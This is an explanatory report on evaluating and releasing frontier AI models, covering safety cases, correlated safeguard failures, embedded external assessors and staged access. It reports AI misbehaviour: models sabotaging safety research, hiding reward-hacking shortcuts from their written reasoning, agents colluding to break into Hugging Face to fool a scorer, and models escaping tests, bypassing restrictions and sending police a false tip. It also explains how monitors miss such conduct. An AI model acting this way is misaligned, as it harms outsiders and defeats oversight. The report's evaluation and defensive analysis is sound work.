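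AISI tested whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised interpreting these results cautiously because models were becoming more aware of evaluations and the tests covered a narrow range of misbehaviour. A model might also misbehave too rarely for any test to catch it.

### Training that improves only the measurement

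Much of this evidence comes from models' written reasoning. The AISI researchers used it to learn why agents stopped or continued, and Williams and colleagues used it to detect dishonesty. This reasoning is informative only while models write down what drives their behaviour, and training can unintentionally change whether they do.

Developers train models partly by rewarding successful work, but a model may find a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the work properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for such shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them in its reasoning.

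Penalising what the model wrote in its reasoning reduced the shortcuts it discussed openly by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The reasoning had become a worse guide to what the model was doing, though someone who watched only the first number would have thought the training was working well. Google uses the case to explain why it does not apply such penalties.

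The same thing can happen with any test that a developer also uses for training, which is another reason to check a repaired model on new prompts. If the failure involved hidden intent, the developer also needs evidence that does not depend on the model's own account, such as a record of which files an agent changed.

AISI's replay raises a related problem for the automatic monitors that developers rely on after release. The researchers note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look justified. A monitor that accepts a model's explanations can therefore miss harm when the model is sincerely wrong, as Mythos 5 may have been, as well as when it is deceptive.

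### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Most of the tests so far measure how often a model does harm. For weapons and cyberattacks, a developer also has to know what a model can do when someone tries hard to use it, and tests can easily underestimate this. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because it had poor tools, too little time or badly written instructions. This is why AISI turned off filters and allowed internet access, though the July incident shows that doing so carries risks.

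Similar limits affected the later simulations. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think it might have attacked more than 8% of the time if they had let it summarise its work and continue. They also looked at why models stopped. Opus 5 and its successors mainly reasoned that an attack was out of bounds or harmful, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly mentioned practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an account. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's because removing an obstacle might raise it.

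The number of attempts matters too. A model that completes a dangerous task one time in ten will probably fail if a tester tries it once. A user who can try ten times and recognize a success has a 65% chance of getting at least one. A developer that reports only the average success rate should also say how many attempts a determined user could make.

People keep improving the software around a model after its release. They connect it to new tools, give it better ways to keep notes, or have several copies work together. These changes may let the model do tasks it couldn't do during testing, even though its weights are the same. A test result just below a capability threshold is therefore weak evidence that the model will stay below it. A developer can test with the best tools available, leave a margin for better ones, and repeat the tests when they appear. Developers cannot recall downloadable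 weights, so the margin for those has to cover every improvement that people will make for as long as they keep copies.

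## Weighing all the evidence, including the chance that the reasoning is wrong

The example developer now has several kinds of evidence, which might include 520 clean prompts, a replay of old conversations and reports from expert testers. It still has to reason from that evidence to a decision. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries write down this kind of reasoning as a safety case, so that others can check it for mistakes.

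### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts from a claim about a system in a particular use. The developer divides that claim into narrower ones until it can support each with evidence, and explains at every step why the narrower claims together establish the broader one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a case whose top claim is that deploying a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The two narrower claims supporting it are that the system, even without safeguards, would not make attackers better at conventional attacks, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

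The explanations that connect claims are easy to neglect. A developer might prove every claim it lists and still have overlooked a harm. For example, a safety case for the GPT-4o update that covered only the harms OpenAI had tests for could have been right about all of them and still missed sycophancy.

There are three main types of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards would stop it (a control argument), or that the model could do the harm but can be trusted not to. Anything that would make an argument fail is a defeater. For a public release, the example developer might write:

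| Type of argument | Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot give useful help with a biological weapon | Experts failed to get such help with the filters off | Better tools or more attempts bring out the ability |
| Control | Filters block answers that would help with fraud | Outsiders attacked the filters for weeks and failed | One new technique gets past every filter |
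| Trustworthiness | The model very rarely gives ordinary users harmful answers | Clean test prompts and replayed conversations | The model behaves better when it recognises a test |

An inability argument is the simplest because it holds no matter who uses the model, but developers can't keep relying on it as models improve. Anthropic could no longer make one with confidence for Opus 4 and added safeguards instead. A control argument fails for downloadable weights because users can remove the filters. If a model is capable and nobody can supervise it closely, developers have to argue that it is trustworthy. The evidence for this is mostly that the model behaved well when observed, but an untrustworthy model might also do so.

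Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much checking a given level of risk requires. Barrett and colleagues note that advanced AI has no such standard, so each developer decides for itself when its case is good enough.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Some safety arguments end in a very small number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this number is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. The total also includes the risk that remains if it is not:

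P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a developer argues that the risk from releasing a system is one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. The possible flaw then contributes 1% of 1%, or 100 in a million, and the developer's estimate contributes about one in a million. The total is about one in 10,000, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw. Halving the chance of a flaw would therefore cut the total by almost half, while lowering the estimate to one in a billion would hardly change it.

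A 1% chance of a flaw is not unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal's papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Ord and colleagues sort errors into those of theory, model and calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction that produced most of the energy. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. For the example developer, a calculation error might be a fault in the scoring software, and a model error might be testing with prompts unlike the public's. An error of theory could be believing that an AI system that refuses requests has learned to avoid harm.

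Experts missed a flaw in the safety report for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. Part of the report's argument put the risk of the collider turning the Earth into an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each of the argument's roughly 30 steps had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion. The report's conclusion was still right even though its argument was flawed, so the formula needs a separate figure for the risk if the argument is flawed.

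Ord and colleagues answer several objections to their method. An estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so the chance that a flaw has made it too high matters little. The method also doesn't forbid everything that might conceivably end the world, such as dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way that dropping a pencil could do this, so refusing to drop it is no safer. Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. In one example, they raise a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who thinks there is a 90% chance that this change is wrong should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

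They have more trouble estimating the risk that remains if the argument is flawed, and admit that people usually have very little idea what it is. In the example above, changing it from 1% to 10% would raise the total tenfold. One reasonable starting point is the risk people estimated before they saw the argument. The example developer initially put the probability that its model was unsafe at 10%, and with a loss ratio of 100 it needs a probability below about 1% for a public release. Suppose a sound safety case would lower the probability to 0.1%, while a flawed one would leave it at 10%. The developer can then release the model only if the chance of a flaw is below about 9%. Reviewers may be able to judge which side of 9% they are on even if they cannot give an exact figure. But if the flaw were hiding a known type of danger, the probability that the model is unsafe could be higher than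 10%, and the developer would need to be even surer that the safety case is sound.

### Long arguments

Barrett and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a seven-component fragment of the cyber case. To be 95% confident in the fragment's conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. By the same arithmetic, a full case with 100 components would need 99.95% confidence in each. They doubt that anyone could justify such figures, particularly for judgements about the future.

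This calculation assumes that the case fails if any component does. A developer can make a stronger case by giving several separate arguments for the same conclusion. Physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider, for example, gave three reasons why black holes created there would not destroy the Earth. Known physics implies that the black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not, they would keep their electric charge, and natural collisions that create the same objects would already have shown whether they were dangerous. If they lost their charge, those that could grow quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one argument, because each later argument addresses the possibility that the one before it is wrong.

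### Safeguards that fail together

Developers use several safeguards for the same reason. Suppose the example developer has two filters, and each misses 10% of attacks when it works as designed. If their misses are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. But suppose there is also a 5% chance that the filters share a flaw that lets every attack through. The expected share of attacks that succeed is then

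5% × 100% + 95% × 1% ≈ 6%

which is six times the figure from simple multiplication. A third filter with the same flaw would reduce this only to about 5.1%. One that missed 10% of attacks but did not share the flaw would reduce it to about 0.6%.

The 6% is also an average of two different situations. The developer will probably see 1% of attacks succeed, but it has a one in 20 chance of having no working protection. Attackers share techniques, so once one of them finds a flaw that defeats the protection, many others will use it.

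In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures in separately written versions of ordinary software are independent. They had students at two universities write 27 versions of the same program separately, and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers had made equivalent mistakes. AI safeguards may have more in common than those programs did. A developer might train two filters on the same list of known attacks, or use one model both to do a task and to monitor it.

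The example developer can check for this by taking the attacks that beat one filter and trying them on the other. It can multiply the two 10% figures only if the second filter also misses about 10% of those attacks. If the second filter misses 60% of them, then 6% of all attacks get past both. This test covers only attacks the testers already know, so the developer still has to allow for a shared flaw that nobody has found.

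### Building the opposing case

Leveson later became a prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that they invite confirmation bias, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. She would rather have engineers look for ways the system could be unsafe.

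Her argument drew on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss of a British military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Leaking fuel had caught fire, probably on a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft type had a recently completed safety case, which should have exposed the danger. Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. The people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

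The inquiry is strong evidence that a bad safety case can give false reassurance. It is weaker evidence that safety cases cause the bias, because the people involved already believed the aircraft was safe and might have missed the fault even without a safety case.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby responded to this kind of criticism with a method called Assurance 2.0, which makes the search for defeaters, or doubts about the argument, part of writing the case. Reviewers try to build the opposing case, and the people writing the case record each doubt. They may refute it, change the system to remove it, or leave it unresolved and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Barrett and colleagues, who applied the method to AI, recommend using reviewers from outside the company who are explicitly tasked with finding flaws. They suggest starting with doubts that are likely to be right, would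 do the most damage to the argument and take little effort to investigate.

For the example developer, one entry might record that the filters are weaker in languages with little training data. It would list which languages the testers tried, what they found, and who accepted the risk for the untested languages. A senior manager could then see the doubt without rediscovering it. The method seems a sensible answer to confirmation bias, but Barrett and colleagues tried it only on a fragment of a case, which doesn't show that it catches more flaws in practice. It also depends on reviewers having enough time and authority. The Nimrod contractor had listed its open hazards, but nobody with the power to ground the aircraft acted on the list.

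### Expert judgement and dissent

Many entries in such a record will depend on expert judgement. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets advised against launching *Challenger* in cold weather because they feared rubber seals in the boosters would fail. They could not prove it, and their managers overruled them. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this with warnings about AI, and argues that the greater the possible harm, the less it should take for a warning to deserve attention. Like experts judging the risks of AI, the engineers had no large trials to draw on. When a choice is unavoidable, people have to use rough and contested probabilities because nothing better exists.

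This principle could let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the credibility of the people raising the alarm matters, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. A developer can apply the same test to warnings from its own staff. A tester who has found real failures before, and can say what result would change their mind, deserves more weight than one who has raised the same alarm about every model.

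Averaging risk estimates can hide dissent. Richard Feynman, who served on the *Challenger* inquiry, reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while some working engineers put it nearer one in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The geometric mean of the two estimates is about one in 3,000, which would still have been much too optimistic. When estimates differ this much, finding out why the two groups disagree is more useful than averaging.

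Experts can also be more precise than their knowledge allows. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that black holes at the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. No physicist can be nearly that sure of not having made a mistake, so the figure is a poor guide to the total risk.

A range can also be too precise if it leaves out the main doubts. In November, for example, METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the earlier rate. METR's main benchmark analysis put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That interval covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the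 data about equally well, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Most of METR's team settled on about twice the earlier rate, though not all of them agreed, and they said that 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. Readers learn much more from this than from "about twice" alone. In its public report in August, Anthropic had described the speed-up of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that it might plausibly have passed two. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close to two the company thought it was.

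### What independent assessors can see and publish

Developers write their own safety cases, so outsiders can challenge one only if they can see the evidence behind it. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The evaluation company Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Evaluators also were not always free to publish their findings. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR wrote.

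In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company, and that the aim is for them to understand its systems as well as its staff do.

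METR began an assessment of Anthropic's pace in August. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail on each organisation's arrangement with OpenAI.

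| Assessor | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the measures meant to control them (six people, four months) | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | In this phase it examines only that run |
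| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception (six weeks) | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' scopes are very narrow and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

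The terms do let assessors expose these limits. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and Transluce will list the access it asked for and did not get. Transluce will also give its full findings, including evidence the public cannot see, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks that assessors should publish their verdicts and as much of their evidence as they can. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify cleanly, and that outside scientists need the evidence to form their own views. With it, they could also tell which assessors are competent and which are too friendly to the company. Companies have reason to worry that publishing would help their rivals, particularly when the evidence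 is about how to speed up AI research. This is a weaker objection to publishing how often a monitor missed misbehaviour.

When the evidence stays private, the public can treat an assessor's verdict like any other test result. If the assessor would approve 90% of unsafe models and all safe ones, its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which barely lowers the odds that a model is unsafe. Public disagreement with a developer is some evidence that an assessor is stricter than that. METR, for example, has disputed Anthropic's view of its early warning threshold. METR (2026) also published both its original review of the company's February risk report and an updated one, which anticipated changes to the report, so readers could compare them.

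### AI models as reviewers

Skilled reviewers are scarce, so developers may want AI models to do some of this work. Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts and estimate the probabilities in a safety case. Outsiders could reproduce these estimates, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models with similar training may make the same mistake, as the two filters did.

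A reviewer also has to look for evidence. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, put four models in charge of imaginary deployments in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. Each could inspect safety evidence first or deploy immediately. Opus 4.8 inspected 96% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 72%, GPT-5.5 68% and OpenAI's older o3 48%. All four inspected more often when the possible harm was severe. In a smaller set of scenarios, every model always inspected when there was no penalty for doing so, but a 60-point penalty reduced the rate to 72% for Opus 4.8, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and 18% for o3.

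Skipping an inspection is sometimes the right choice. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and a cancelled deployment scored zero. If an undiscovered problem always caused a failure, inspecting would be worth 150 points multiplied by the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 at 70%. An inspection that took 30 points off the score would therefore be worthwhile at 70% but not at 10%. The models' explanations were mostly based on expected value, yet raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased the inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. When Tafveez changed one feature of a scenario at a time, probability often appeared in the models' explanations although it had little effect on their choices.

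These were artificial scenarios with points at stake, and better models than the four tested are now available. But a developer that uses AI agents to assemble a safety case can avoid the problem with little effort by making the important checks compulsory and keeping its own log of which evidence the agents opened.

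## Choosing who gets access first

The standard the example developer wrote in advance allows it to release its model only to named partners. It could start with paying customers if it had better evidence, and would have to keep testing internally if the evidence were worse. The choice of first users affects what the developer can learn and who gets hurt if the model is unsafe.

| Level | What the developer can learn | What it cannot learn | Who is exposed | Can it reverse the step? |
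|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | What the model can do with safeguards reduced, and how it behaves on staff's long tasks | How strangers would use or attack it | Staff, and anyone whose systems the model can reach | Yes |
| Named partners | Whether it helps with specialist work, and how it behaves in unfamiliar systems | How attackers would behave | Partners, their customers and the owners of systems they work on | Yes, by ending the agreements |
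| Paying customers | Whether filters stop misuse without blocking legitimate work | How people who avoid identifying themselves would use it | Customers, and the users of products they build | Yes, but those products may stop working |
| General public | Everyday faults, and some failures too rare for earlier stages | Harms that users don't notice or report | Everyone | It can stop further use, but not undo past conversations |
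| Downloadable weights | What outside researchers find and choose to publish | How most people use or alter their copies | Everyone, for as long as copies exist | No |

A developer generally learns more as it widens access. Downloadable weights are the exception, because the developer cannot see what people do with their copies.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that AI software is a tool as well as a piece of information, so people can use it without possessing it. The developer has to restrict what users do with the system and stop them from modifying or reverse engineering it to escape the restrictions. Shevlane favoured cloud services because both tasks are easier when the software runs on the developer's computers. A year later, Solaiman, who had worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 release, set out the six levels described earlier. She found that large companies mostly kept their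 powerful systems closed, while organisations founded on openness published theirs.

Structured access is meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. It does little to prevent a model from causing harm while only its developer is using it, which happened several times in 2026.

### Harm during internal testing

The Hugging Face break-in began with a routine test of what models could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that, to see the models' full abilities, the company had given them weaker safeguards than its products have. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage, so a standard that applied only to public releases would not have covered that model.

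In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI found that the attack did not improve their scores.

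Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. OpenAI also missed warnings in late May, when one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was, and testing resumed after repairs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too favorable, since the company has improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

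OpenAI paused part of its training, isolated its test systems more thoroughly, and began to require monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of other unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. By November, OpenAI was training models without an internet connection and could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

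After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests. It missed a fourth, from January, which staff found in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. A developer that has never seen its models do harm in internal testing may therefore not have looked hard enough.

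Less capable models can cause trouble too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, and accessing data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the impact minimal and these actions much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts one case, in which the company had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest current model, and ordinary customers could already use it.

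Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of protection, the set-up of the test environment. The company added a program that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to disconnect tests from the internet by default and to confirm that every task is solvable. Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second statement was false in the break-ins, which may have led Claude to treat real systems as simulated. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

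These changes protect outsiders, but they also limit what internal tests can reveal. A test without the live internet is less like real use, and models may more easily recognise it as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little indication of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse.

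Tests with reduced safeguards also measure a different system from the one customers use. OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standing instructions and supporting software could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in the same kind of test. A developer needs results with reduced safeguards to protect people during testing, and results from the full product to predict what customers will experience.

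### GPT-2 and what its release proved

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and held back the rest. OpenAI explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email, or flood social media with abuse. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

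OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Outside researchers studied the larger versions between stages. A group at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' writing out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last increase in size added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text. It saw people discussing misuse in public forums but found minimal evidence of actual misuse.

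OpenAI could not have held the model back indefinitely. In August 2019, two graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full version, trained using OpenAI's description of its methods. The delay provided several months, some of which went into useful research.

In March 2025, OpenAI cited the episode as an example of outdated thinking. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single leap. It said this belief leads to treating current systems with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power", as it had done with GPT-2. OpenAI now expected gradual progress, in which developers make each system safer by learning from the one before.

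Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He argued that OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which is the approach it now recommends, and that this did not depend on expecting a sudden leap in AI. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but did not think this made it a responsible choice given what people knew in 2019. He also objected to a burden of proof under which developers keep releasing models until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

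Brundage is right about the history, since OpenAI did release GPT-2, one version at a time. But the harmless outcome is weak evidence of whether the caution was disproportionate. Suppose OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse at 5% and thought an unsafe release 100 times worse than a needless delay. The expected-loss rule favours holding a model back when L, the ratio of those two losses, multiplied by the prior odds of misuse is greater than 1. Here the product is 100 × 1/19, or about 5.3, so the rule favours delay, even though there was a 95% chance that nothing bad would happen and the delay would look foolish in hindsight.

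The outcome doesn't show that the caution was right either. If L had been 10, perhaps because propagandists could already hire people to write for them, the product would have been about 0.53 and the rule would have favoured immediate release. OpenAI never published either number, so nobody can use them to check its reasoning.

A long series of such decisions would be more informative than one. If a developer gave each of 100 models a 5% chance of causing serious harm, released them all and saw no serious harm, its estimates were almost certainly too high, because that result would occur only 0.6% of the time if they were accurate. The GPT-2 record also comes from a staged release, so it shows what happened after months of preparation, and much less about what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. Mowshowitz makes a related complaint that people who dismiss the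 decision as silly need to understand exactly why it was a mistake before they draw a lesson from it.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, but in 2026 Anthropic staged access to its strongest models by user. In April, citing a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability, Anthropic limited the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Approved organisations could use Mythos 5, which ran without the cyber safeguards.

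Anthropic kept this division for later versions. Its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Restricted access, which began as a stage before wider release, has become a lasting arrangement for people whose work the safeguards would block.

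Project Glasswing showed what the model could do for skilled users with real software to protect. It also showed that people fix flaws much more slowly than AI finds them, which no laboratory test would have revealed. By November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of those flaws had a recorded fix. Early access for defenders is much less useful if most of the flaws they learn about stay unfixed.

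Anthropic learned much less from the limited stage about the safeguards Fable depends on. It says that some early partners work with reduced safeguards because the full ones would interfere with defensive work. Even if these partners use a model for a long time without trouble, that is almost no evidence that a filter they don't have would stop an attacker. To test its filters, the company needs a different kind of trial, such as the public attacks on its classifiers in 2025.

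Low rates of misbehaviour among careful users can also be misleading. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. At just under that rate, the example developer's 100 million weekly conversations could still include nearly 10,000 such cases. The digest also says that Anthropic urged Glasswing partners not to leave the model unmonitored.

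Choosing trustworthy partners reduces the risk of misuse, but does not stop a model from misbehaving on its own. The UK's AISI is about as trustworthy as a partner can be, yet Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during AISI's tests in July. At the end of August, almost three months after releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic was still writing safety practices for the organisations that use it. It would have been better to have them ready at release, because those organisations run the model without the safeguards that protect Fable's users.

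Wide access also revealed how criminals work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models from December 2025 to August 2026. It finds more risk in attackers using AI at every step of an attack, which lets them work faster and hit more targets with fewer resources, than in AI writing new exploits, which had been many commentators' main worry. A partner programme built around finding software flaws was unlikely to reveal this.

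### Downloadable weights

Releasing weights requires stronger evidence than hosting a model because harm continues after the developer finds a fault. Suppose a fault does the same harm each week. If the developer withdrew a hosted model after two weeks but people kept using a downloaded version for two years, the downloaded version would do 52 times as much harm. A loss ratio of 100 for the hosted model would become 5,200 for the weights. Someone who began with a 10% probability that the model is unsafe would need a likelihood ratio of about 0.002, instead of 0.09, to justify release.

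Publishing weights also removes the developer's chance to catch misuse. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI said it had cut off groups that were using its hosted models to help with cyberattacks. It could not have done this if the groups had been running the models on their own hardware.

The number of people who can try to alter the model matters as well. Suppose that each outside team has a 0.5% chance of finding a way to make a downloaded model dangerous. If 1,000 teams try independently, there is a 99% chance that at least one succeeds, and that team can then share the altered model with everyone else. If the model were hosted instead, its developer could respond to the first success by fixing the weakness.

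Limiting who may download the weights helps only while every recipient keeps them secure. If 1,000 approved researchers each had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. Solaiman discusses the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked before the planned public release. A developer should therefore apply the standard for full publication before it sends weights to a large group.

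OpenAI tried to meet such a standard by retraining and testing the larger model it published in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), by Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company, reports that the retrained version was still weaker than OpenAI's hosted model o3. In biology, it was only slightly ahead of the open models then available.

OpenAI's researchers are better at training models than most attackers, so the result is reassuring about the methods available in 2025. But people can apply later methods to the same weights, and the baseline for comparison with other open models rises with each release.

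A newer approach keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far longer than earlier protections had lasted. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering is also harder to apply to hacking, because much of the knowledge an attacker needs is also needed to write good software.

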